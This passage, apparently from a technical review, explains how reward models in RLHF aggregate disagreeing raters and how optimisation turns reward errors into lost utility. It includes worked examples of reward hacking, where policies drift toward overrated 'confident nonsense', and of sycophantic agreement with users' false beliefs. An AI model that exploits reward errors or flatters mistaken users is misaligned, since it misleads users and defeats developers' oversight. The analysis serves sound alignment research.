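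Xia and colleagues tested their methods on film reviews, summaries and dialogue, with AI judges that they had deliberately biased towards the first answer, the longer answer or the judge's own style. The judges agreed with the target labels on 63–67% of pairs. With target labels on 20% of the data, the corrected methods did better than mixing the target and biased labels, and nearly as well as training on all the available clean labels. A stronger reward model supplied the target labels for film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other two tasks, so no people labelled pairs for these tests. The results are good evidence that the correction can recover one model's preferences from another's biased labels, but weaker evidence about human feedback.

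The method also treats the human labels as the standard. *ABC-Align* (2026), which combines the two kinds of label in a similar way, makes the same assumption in a simulation where the human labels contain only random noise and the AI teacher's reward is consistently biased. When people share the error, the correction can make the AI judge less accurate. If 60% of raters choose the wrong rice answer and an AI judge chooses it only 20% of the time, the method treats the 40-point difference as the judge's bias and raises the judge's rate to 60%.

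## Disagreement between people

When raters split 60 to 40 on whether reheated rice is safe to eat, some of them are wrong, because the question has a correct answer. But people can also disagree when each label correctly records what that person wants. Suppose two people compare a short and a long summary of the same report. One has a meeting in five minutes and prefers the short summary, while the other has to write a detailed reply and prefers the long one.

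Pooled labels mix differences in taste with error, and so do most estimates of labelling noise. Asking each person the same question twice would help separate the two, because people who disagree only in taste would make the same choice again.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, including who the rater is. In its example, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. A reward model trained on everyone's choices would give lower scores to answers that mention the grant. Most users would benefit slightly, but some low-income students would never learn how they could afford college.

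### A pooled reward model as a vote

Suppose 100 people rank three summaries from best to worst. 55 people rank them short, medium, long, and the other 45 rank them medium, long, short. The Borda count is a voting rule that scores each option by the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins.

| Summary | Against short | Against medium | Against long | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
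| Medium | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Long | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The medium summary wins, although a majority would choose the short one over either alternative.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled choices ranks responses by their average win rate against the other responses. The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often and that the model can give each response any score. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Once the model is fitted, each response's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the response that wins more often must have the higher score.

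In the example, the best-fitting score for the medium summary is 0.53 higher than the short summary's, which is 0.99 higher than the long summary's. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer the medium summary to the short one, but only 45% do. More labels wouldn't change this, because no set of three scores can reproduce all three choice rates.

The Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable over ones that some people love and others dislike. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups:

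| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants detail | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants brevity | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mildly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, the medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so it gets the highest reward despite having the lowest average utility.

The ranking also depends on which responses developers include in the comparisons. In the 55–45 vote, the medium summary owes its lead to its easy wins over the long one. If long summaries made up less than 10% of the sampled responses and the other two were equally common, the short summary would come top instead. Shirali and colleagues found similar effects in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four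 possible answers as options and estimated how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each. The Borda winner was no group's first choice, and a moderate change in how often each answer appeared as an opponent produced a different winner. (The survey didn't ask anyone to compare responses, so the choice rates were estimates too.)

Even the way developers clean the data can change which response ranks first. If they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, the reward model ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority vote, which Halpern and colleagues identify as the Copeland rule. The short summary would then rank first.

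Voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count. If the 55 people who like short summaries pretended to prefer long ones to medium ones, the medium summary's count would fall to 45% and the short one would win with 55%. Raters who knew how developers used their labels could do the same.

Pooling isn't always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent across responses and follow the same well-behaved distribution for each response. The second condition fails when one response divides people much more than another, as information about the grant does.

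### How noise changes the winner

Take two answers, A and B, and two groups of people. Assume for now that we can compare utilities between people on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Group | Share | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Second | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.36 | 0.70 |

B is much better on average because the first group would lose little by getting B, while the second group would lose everything by getting A.

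Suppose people choose A with probability σ(c × (utility of A − utility of B)), where c is again their consistency. If c is 10, the first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so B wins with 56% of all choices. If c is 50, the first group chooses A 99% of the time, and A wins with about 60%. The winner changes from B to A when c reaches about 16.

Everyone's utilities stayed the same, so the reward model got worse because the raters became more consistent. At c = 50, the first group makes too few mistakes to show how weak its preference is, so that preference counts for almost as much as the second group's strong one.

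This mistake can't be detected from the labels, because they would be almost the same if A really were better on average. Suppose the second group instead valued A at 0.5 and B at 0.6. A would then be slightly better on average, at 0.56 against 0.54. At c = 50, people would choose A 59.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% in the original case. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version for people who always choose the option they value more. Even with unlimited data, no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from these people's anonymous comparisons.

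### How much utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this loss as a ratio:

distortion = highest attainable average utility / average utility of the policy obtained.

A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations. In the example above, always giving A has a ratio of 0.70/0.36, or 1.94. Their model is the one we just used, with every person following a Bradley–Terry formula with the same c. (They call c the temperature and write it as β, which stands for optimisation pressure here.)

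They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c/2) × (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c)),

which is about c/2 when c is large. If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, c is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens, so a very strong preference moves the choice rate only a little more than a fairly strong one. If the chance of choosing an answer rose in a straight line with the difference in utility, the average choice rate would reveal the average difference.

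In the proof, this makes the best answer look no better than the others. For example, when c = 10 and a prompt has many possible answers, about 9% of people might value one special answer at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 91% value the special answer at 0 and the others at 0.02. When choosing between the special answer and another, people in the first group pick the special one about 100% of the time, and people in the second group pick it about 45% of the time. Across everyone, that averages to 50%, the same as for any two of the other answers. The special answer has an average utility of 0.091 and the others 0.018, but even unlimited comparisons can't show which one is special.

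A second comparison from each person could help, because the same people would keep choosing the special answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the different kinds of rater if their utilities meet certain structural conditions.

Standard training has weaker guarantees. Without a limit on KL divergence, its distortion can reach about c when c is large, which is twice the unavoidable amount, but never exceeds roughly c²/4. Gölz and colleagues show that with a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with c. If developers pair particular responses rather than drawing each one independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large whatever the value of c.

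As an example of the exponential case, suppose that 99.9% of people value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, while 0.1% value Y at 1 and the others at 0. With c = 10, Z nearly always beats both X and Y. But Y beats Z about 10 times in 10,000, because of the few people who value Y, while X beats Z only about 6 times. If almost all the comparisons involve Z, the reward model gives Y a higher score than X. Suppose also that the reference policy produces X and Y equally often, and Z so rarely that training can't make it common within the limit. Training then favours Y, although the average utility of X is about 100 times that of Y.

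That example requires training data very different from what the reference policy writes. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. It shows that when rewards are capped and the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, the distortion of standard training grows only in proportion to c, the same rate as the best possible guarantee. The exponential result is therefore much less worrying for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's responses, though they still face the loss that no method can avoid.

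### Nash learning

Nash learning from human feedback predicts how often people would choose one response over another, rather than giving each response a single score. It treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and the one whose response more people prefer does better. The aim is a policy that no other policy can beat on average.

If one response beats every other by majority, the policy from Nash learning always gives that response, so it would choose the short summary in the 55–45 vote. If majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a by the same margin, the policy gives each response a third of the time. Such cycles can arise even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

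Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning's distortion never exceeds the unavoidable limit, whatever the reference policy, the cap on KL divergence or the way developers choose pairs to compare. The Nash policy's responses are preferred at least half the time against those of any policy allowed under the cap, including the one with the highest average utility. This would not be possible if the Nash policy's average utility were too far below that policy's.

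This guarantee covers only the worst case, so Nash learning doesn't necessarily do better in every case. With only two answers, it picks whichever the majority prefers, so at c = 50 it would also choose A in our example. The worst case is also a poor guide to typical losses. At c = 50, no method can guarantee a ratio below 25, but choosing A in our example gives a ratio of 1.94.

An experiment in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives some idea of actual losses. It used ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people to simulate one comparison per person. Each policy chose a coffee at random, with probabilities that had to stay fairly close to equal. For each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, the experiment compared how well each policy served the group with how well the best fixed policy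 for that group served it.

| Policy | Average distortion in the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| Nash learning for everyone | 1.28 |
| Equal chance of each coffee | 1.12 |
| Adjusted to each person's groups | 1.08 |

The simulated people always chose the coffee they had rated higher, a setting in which the theory offers no guarantees. Even so, the losses were modest. Compared with serving the coffees at random, Nash learning raised the overall average rating but lowered the average for several groups. The group-adjusted policy did best in all six groups. However, the team chose the groups partly by looking at a sample of the ratings, and the experiment had only four coffees, far fewer options than the possible outputs of a language model.

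### Keeping the disagreement

Developers can try to represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model to give each response a range of possible scores, with a probability for each. They tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on all the labels preferred the harmful response on 25% of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Their model did so on 32% when they used its average scores, but on only 13% when they used a pessimistic score from the bottom of each range. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. The hidden difference between raters in this test was in their instructions, so the results are weaker evidence about raters with different values.

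Another approach uses several reward functions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) defines a weighted set of reward functions as pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of people who prefer A equals the share of the weight on functions that score A higher. If 60% of people prefer A, functions with 60% of the weight should score A higher. The method needs several labels per pair but not the raters' identities.

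A small set of reward functions can closely approximate the share of people who prefer one response to another. If we drew 25 people at random and used their own preferences as the reward functions, the expected squared error on any pair of responses would be at most 0.01, because the variance of a share estimated from k people is at most 1/(4k). In practice, nobody can observe people's full preferences, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time and train each on the error that remains. On four datasets, two to four models were enough to beat the best possible single reward function on held-out prompts.

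That comparison is less impressive than it sounds because the single reward function had to predict that everyone would choose the higher-scoring response, which gives a squared error of 0.09 on a pair that splits 70 to 30. A single Bradley–Terry model can predict 70% and have no error on that pair. The advantage of the set is that each of its reward functions can lead to a different policy, and the reward models in the experiment did rank new responses differently.

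How much people gain then depends on how developers use the set. In the example with A and B, the options compare as follows:

| What the system does | Average utility |
|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0.36 |
| Gives A 60% of the time, at random | 0.50 |
| Always gives B | 0.70 |
| Gives each person their own favourite | 0.76 |

Choosing a reward function at random reproduces the split in opinion, but it often gives people the answer they don't want and does worse on average than giving everyone B. Letting users pick the policy they prefer would do best, provided they know which one that is.

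Halpern and colleagues also warn against applying pairwise calibration everywhere. On highly contested questions, they suggest that a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than an answer that reflects the spread of public opinion.

### Correcting for each rater

If developers know who gave each rating, they can adjust for individual differences, such as some people giving everything higher scores than others do. The PRISM dataset makes this possible because each participant scored many responses. Raj's *PEBS* fits a straight line for each rater that converts the reward model's score into the rating that person would probably give. The line's offset accounts for how generous or harsh the rater generally is, and its slope accounts for how much of the scale they use.

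A few ratings aren't enough to fit a reliable line for a rater, so the method pulls each rater's line towards the average for all raters. Suppose a rater's first five ratings average 20 points higher than expected. If generosity varies between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 20, then the variance is 100 for generosity and 400/5 = 80 for the noise in this rater's average. The best estimate of the rater's generosity is then 100/180 of the 20 points, or about 11.

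Adjusting the reward model's scores with a separate slope for each rater, rather than one slope for everyone, lowered the error in predicting a rater's new scores by 8.58% on PRISM and by 9.66% on PluriHarms, a set of harmfulness ratings. The method doesn't require retraining the reward model, but it can't represent much disagreement. A line with a positive slope rescales a person's predicted scores without changing their order. If one person prefers short summaries and another prefers long ones, the corrected model still predicts the same favourite for both.

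Personalised reward models can predict different favourite responses for different users. Halpern and colleagues' survey describes methods that share most of the model between users, since few users give enough feedback to train a separate one. One approach learns a few common reward components and estimates how much weight each user gives them. For example, a user might give brevity a weight of 0.8 and detail 0.2, and a few choices could be enough to estimate those weights.

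The survey also warns that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Personalisation can preserve mistakes too. A user who wrongly believes that reheating makes old rice safe will keep choosing answers that agree, and a personalised model could learn to treat that belief as a preference.

### Whose preferences to average

All these methods require choosing a population to represent, and labels can't determine which choice is right. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the central welfare question.

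If 95% of the raters in the example belonged to the first group, A would be the better answer for the raters, with an average utility of 0.57 against 0.53, while B would still be better for users who split 60 to 40. A developer who knew each rater's group could reweight the labels to match the users, but would still have to decide whether to count only current users, all potential users, or also people who never use the system but are affected by its answers.

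Averaging also assumes that one unit of utility means the same for everyone. If we divide the second group's utilities by ten, A becomes the better answer on average, at 0.36 against 0.34. If this group were also ten times as consistent, its members would make the same choices as before. We therefore can't tell from comparisons whether they care ten times as much or are ten times as consistent.

Shirali and colleagues partly defend using average utility. Adding 5 to all of one person's utilities changes neither that person's choices nor the ranking of responses by average utility. But it can change who is worst off, and therefore which response is best for the worst-off person. They also argue that weighting people unequally would need a strong justification.

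This is a good reason to prefer averages when comparisons are all we have, but it doesn't show that averages are fair. Halpern and colleagues' survey compares a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Both average 2, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Averages also give great weight to intense preferences, which helps the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous in other cases.

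Developers have to make these judgements for personalised models too. If a user wants to hear only one side of a political dispute, the developer has to decide whether the reward model should learn that preference.

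## How optimisation turns reward errors into lost utility

Errors in a reward model cause harm only when a developer uses the scores to choose between responses. Choosing by score then favours overrated responses as well as good ones, because both can score highly.

Suppose the true utility U of a policy's responses follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The reward model's score is r = U + e, where the error e is independent of U and follows the same distribution, so it averages zero across all responses. We then draw n responses and keep the one with the highest score.

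| n | Score of the chosen response | Its true utility | Proxy gap | True utility if we chose by U | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.73 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.13 |

On average, half of the chosen response's score is error, because true utility U and error e have equal variance and so contribute equally to a high score. At n = 100, the score overstates true utility by 1.77, but choosing by r instead of U loses only 0.73 in utility. The overstatement and the loss both grow with n, but true utility also grows, so a growing overstatement doesn't mean that optimisation is making responses worse.

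### The covariance rule

A short calculation shows how optimisation changes any trait f of the responses to a prompt, such as their length or true utility. Under the KL-penalised solution at pressure β, the average of f is

E_β[f] = E_ref[f e^(βr)] / E_ref[e^(βr)].

Differentiating this ratio with respect to β gives

dE_β[f]/dβ = E_β[f r] − E_β[f] E_β[r] = Cov_β(f, r).

So the average of a trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy reward, calculated over the current policy's responses. Gaikwad proves this identity and applies it to the error r − U:

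- The average score changes at the rate Var(r), so it never falls.
- Average true utility changes at the rate Cov(U, r).
- The proxy gap changes at the difference between them, Var(r) − Cov(U, r).

In the selection example, Var(r) is 2 and Cov(U, r) is 1, so the gap and true utility rise equally fast as β increases. If r = U/2 instead, the gap falls while true utility still rises. Gaikwad rules this case out by assuming that the error has a positive covariance with the score.

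True utility falls only when Cov(U, r) is negative. The covariance can become negative even if it starts out positive, because training changes the mix of responses. Suppose 60% of the reference policy's answers are mediocre, with a utility and score of 4, and 39% are good, with a utility and score of 8. The other 1% are confident nonsense, with a utility of 0 but a score of 12.

| β | Average score | Average true utility | Share of nonsense |
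|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 1% |
| 0.4 | 7.5 | 6.4 | 9% |
| 1 | 10.3 | 3.3 | 58% |
| 2 | 11.9 | 0.1 | 99% |

Across the reference policy's answers, the score r and utility U have a correlation of 0.83. Light optimisation raises utility because it mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers remain, further optimisation mostly replaces good answers with nonsense. If U and r were jointly normal, Cov(U, r) would be the same at every β, so utility could not first rise and then fall.

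### Agreement with false beliefs

Now let f be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it corrects the user. If a share p of the policy's responses agree, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing responses − average score of correcting responses).

If agreeing responses score 0.5 points higher on average and p is 30%, agreement initially rises by about 10 percentage points per unit of β. If p is 1%, it initially rises by only about 0.5 percentage points per unit. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a policy confident in its own knowledge is largely protected, although strong enough optimisation can still make a rare behaviour common.

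Whether agreement rises or falls can also depend on the strength of optimisation. Suppose all corrections score 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 4. Agreeing responses have the lower average score, so light optimisation reduces their share from 30% to 28% at β = 0.25. At β = 1, their share rises to 50% because stronger optimisation favours the few that score 4.

Best-of-n follows a similar rule. Ignoring ties, it multiplies a response's probability by nQ^(n−1), where Q is the share of the reference policy's responses that the response outscores. This factor averages 1 over the reference policy, so

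E_n[f] − E_ref[f] = n × Cov_ref(f, Q^(n−1)).

When n is large, best-of-n sampling almost always selects a response near the top of the reward model's ranking. Suppose 20% of all responses agree with the user, but 60% of the top-scoring 5% do. If agreement is equally common throughout the rest of the ranking, the share of selected responses that agree with the user rises to 22% with best-of-2, 41% with best-of-16 and 60% with best-of-100.

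Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward scores predict if optimisation will increase or decrease a model's agreement with mistaken users. Using responses from one language model, they divided prompts by whether agreeing or correcting responses scored higher on average. They then applied best-of-n to a different model. As n grew, agreement with mistaken users rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others. The policy also agreed with mistaken users more often after training with proximal policy optimisation than before.

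Some match was likely because reward scores were used both to sort the prompts and to select the responses. But the match carried over from one model's responses, written under instructions to agree or correct, to another model's ordinary responses.

### Rare but enormous errors

The chance of very large reward errors affects how much utility optimisation can lose. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Normally distributed errors have light tails.

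*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors have heavy tails. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people target it.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A policy can raise its average score by making responses with enormous errors slightly more common:

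| Error above | Frequency in the reference policy | New frequency | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | about 1.5 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | about 1.5 | 0.0017 |

The gain stays the same while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the errors were standard normal, these divergences would allow the average error to rise by at most 0.41 and 0.06. With heavy tails, the gain can be as large as we like with almost no divergence. Nearly all of the policy's responses stay the same, so true utility barely changes if its own distribution has light tails.

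This proves that such policies exist but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues accept this and think training with a fixed penalty might well improve utility too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a set level, because the policy could then raise its score more by making its rare errors larger than by improving its ordinary responses.

If the error has light tails and is independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty provably raises expected utility without limit. More generally, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimisation remains useful when utility has a heavier tail than the error, and gets progressively worse as the error's tail becomes relatively heavier.

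### Errors that depend on quality

Even light-tailed errors can stop expected utility from growing without limit if the errors depend on utility. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, utility is standard normal. Responses with utility between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, while all other responses are scored exactly. The errors average zero at every level of utility. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from responses with utility between −1 and 1 that have large positive errors, so expected utility stays bounded as the score rises. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but it is 1, because the responses in this range with utility near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score.

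Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, study two kinds of dependence. When utility and error are jointly normal, the expected utility of responses scoring above a high threshold m is about

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of utility, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. If a is larger than b, this always grows with m. But if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score costs about a quarter of a point of utility.

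They also show that in the favourable case, the correlation between score and utility among responses scoring above m approaches zero as m rises. A developer who found almost no correlation among top-scoring responses might therefore conclude that optimisation had stopped helping, even though utility was still rising.

In their other case, utility averages 1 and is never negative, the error has a heavy tail, and bad responses are the most likely to have large errors. Selecting for high scores then drives expected utility towards 0, its lowest possible value. With one choice of parameters, expected utility is about 0.14 among responses scoring above 10 and about 0.003 among those scoring above 20. Surprisingly, in this example a lighter tail makes utility fall faster, because a large error is then stronger evidence of a bad response.

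Real reward models show little sign of heavy tails so far. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with each of two open reward models. They also used one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. A policy that used the best example they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03 points at a divergence of 13.35. A policy that gave only the top one in 600,000 of its ordinary responses would have the same divergence.

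This is decent evidence about two fairly small models, but a stronger search might find larger errors. The tests also measured scores rather than errors. If the errors have light tails, dependence between error and utility is a more likely explanation for why heavy optimisation sometimes makes responses worse. Kwa and colleagues also favour this explanation.

### Errors that an average hides

Errors also do more damage when they affect responses that are rare in the training data but common after optimisation. In the nonsense example, the reward model was exactly right on 99% of the reference policy's answers.

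Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this problem with two quantities. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses is

ε² = E_ref[(r − U)²].

The coverage of a target policy π* is

C = E_π*[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

A larger C means worse coverage. If π* always gives one particular response and the reference policy gives it 1% of the time, C is 100.

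Huang and colleagues prove that for any method of choosing responses, there are a true reward and a reward model with error ε² for which

regret compared with π* ≥ ¼ √(C ε²).

The result applies when true and predicted rewards lie in a fixed range, the method's only information about quality comes from the reward model, and C is at least 16.

For example, suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. The reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on 1% of responses and exact on the rest, since 1% of 0.5² is 0.0025, or 0.05². If the best responses are in that 1%, the error is large where accuracy matters most, even though the average error is small. With C = 100, the bound on regret is 0.125. A low average error therefore doesn't guarantee low regret. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a typical reward model has regret this high.

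For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper limit on regret with two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to C/n, because more draws make a good response more likely to be among them. The other grows as √(nε²), because best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely and so can multiply the mean squared error by at most n. With ε = 0.05, the typical error among chosen responses could reach 0.2 at n = 16 and 0.5 at n = 100.

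Even the best choice of n may not achieve the lowest possible regret. Ignoring logarithmic factors, cutting ε² by a factor of 1,000 lowers the regret bound for best-of-n by a factor of 10, while the best possible bound falls by a factor of about 32. Best-of-n can match the best possible rate if no response is much more common under π* than under the reference policy.

Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, describe a similar problem with learned simulators. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average but wrong about one crucial event that a policy learns to bring about repeatedly. They propose training the simulator against the policy whose value it misestimates most. In control tasks, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. For reward models, a similar approach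 would need people to keep judging the responses that the current policy uses to exploit the reward model, and it wouldn't correct errors those people share.

### Valued features missing from the score

Leaving something people value out of the reward does no direct damage if the policy can improve everything else without giving it up. The omission becomes a problem when the features compete for a limited resource. Kwa and colleagues cite work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on this case.

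Suppose an answer can have 100 words, divided between facts and safety warnings. An answer with f words of facts and w words of warnings has utility √f + √w, but its reward model score is only √f.

| Words of facts | Words of warnings | Score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Optimisation helps at first because the original answer has too few facts. It then replaces warnings with facts that are worth less. The score always measures the value of the facts accurately, so more labels about facts wouldn't help. Without a word limit, the policy could add facts and keep the warnings.

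### When errors do no harm

An error that is the same for every response to a prompt causes no regret. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the top-scoring response has a true utility at most 2ε below that of the best response. The ε limit must hold for every response the policy might give, including those that nobody has rated. More optimisation keeps improving true utility as long as U and r have a positive covariance under every policy that training passes through, although the improvement might be smaller than with a perfect reward model.

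Bounded rewards limit how large the gap can get. If r and U both lie between 0 and 1, the average score can rise by at most 1. By the covariance rule, the total rise is the integral of Var(r) over β, so Var(r) can't stay above any fixed positive number as β grows without limit, which means the covariance between the error and the score can't either. Gaikwad's theorem that the gap becomes infinite assumes that this covariance stays above a fixed positive number, which contradicts the paper's assumption that rewards are bounded.

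A bounded gap between reward and true utility can still cover the whole range, though. Scores in the nonsense example never exceeded 12, yet true utility fell almost to zero. Imposing a limit can also create new errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading AI that, if developers cap its reward, has no incentive to increase gains or reduce losses beyond the cap.

### Penalties for leaving the reference policy

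Using a KL penalty assumes that the reward model is most reliable on responses like those the reference policy already writes. When true utility lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality guarantees that average utility can't fall more than √(KL/2) below the reference policy's, however large the reward errors are. At a divergence of 0.02, average utility can fall by at most 0.1. At a divergence of 2 or more, the guarantee is uninformative because the bound is at least 1, the full range of utility. The penalty also doesn't correct reward errors on common responses, such as those that repeat a widely shared myth.

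Huang and colleagues recommend a chi-squared penalty, which is stricter about making rare responses common:

D(π) = ½ E_ref[(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) − 1)²].

With a penalty of weight b, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by (r − λ)/b, or by zero if this is negative. Here r is the response's score, and λ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

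In the nonsense example, no KL penalty gives an average utility above about 6.4. A chi-squared penalty with b = 1.64 gives 7.6, because it eliminates the mediocre answers while the nonsense rises to only 5%. (With a very small b, nonsense takes over here too.)

The chi-squared penalty works well here because the rare, high-scoring answers are bad. If they really were worth 12, the same policy would have an average utility of only 8.2, while a weak KL penalty, at β = 2, would reach 11.9. Both penalties limit rare responses whether they are overrated or excellent, but the chi-squared penalty limits the highest-scoring ones more.

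Huang and colleagues turn the chi-squared rule into a sampling method that needs no further training of the policy. They prove that it achieves the best possible regret, up to a constant factor, if developers choose b well. For a fixed b, its performance stays at or above a guaranteed level however many responses it draws. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while their method avoided the decline. The ideal b depends on ε² and C, which developers generally don't know.

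### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much. For J models whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the error of the average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The table applies this formula to the selection example, with normal errors that are independent of U.

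| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average's error | True utility of the best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.05 |

Perfect scores would give 2.51, so with a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of models recovers less than half of the loss from using one model.

Disagreement between the models doesn't reveal the error they share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by adding any quantity to the true utility of a response and subtracting it from every model's error. Every score stays the same, so the scores alone can't show which version of the utility is correct. The models may disagree widely while their average is accurate, or agree closely on a bad response.

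Checking the models against a single stronger model creates a different problem, because any noise in the stronger model's scores looks like an error that all the others share. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside standards can remove this effect if the standards' errors are independent of each other and of the models' errors. For example, developers could use an exact checker and a separate AI judge.

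They also prove limits on the utility lost by choosing the highest-scoring of K responses. Apart from any constant offset, if the average's error has light tails with a variance-like parameter v, its score overstates the chosen response's utility by at most √(2v log K) on average, and the regret is at most twice that. With v = 1 and K = 100, the limits are 3.0 and 6.1. The actual figures in the selection example are lower, at 1.77 and 0.73, but the limits hold however the errors depend on utility. They also apply when the search adapts to earlier scores, provided that the errors on each new response still meet the same condition, which may fail when training moves into unfamiliar text.

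### Scoring uncertain responses lower

Developers can also use disagreement to lower the scores of responses on which the models differ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a general formula for doing this. They imagine an adversary who can shift belief towards lower rewards but pays a KL cost for doing so. The resulting cautious score is

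−b log E[e^(−r/b)],

where the average runs over the reward models and a smaller b means more caution. Hahami and colleagues show that three common rules are special cases. A very large b gives the ordinary average, and b close to zero gives the lowest score from any model. If the uncertainty is normal, the formula becomes the average minus the variance divided by 2b.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 2 and the other two give it −1:

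| Rule | b = 1 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Cautious score | 0.43 | −0.60 |
| Average minus variance/(2b) | 0.60 | −1.80 |
| Lowest score | −1 | −1 |

With b = 0.25, the variance rule gives a score below the lowest score from any model in the ensemble, because the actual scores aren't normally distributed. Small ensembles also give poor estimates of variance. Hahami and colleagues calculate a typical relative error of about 71% with five models.

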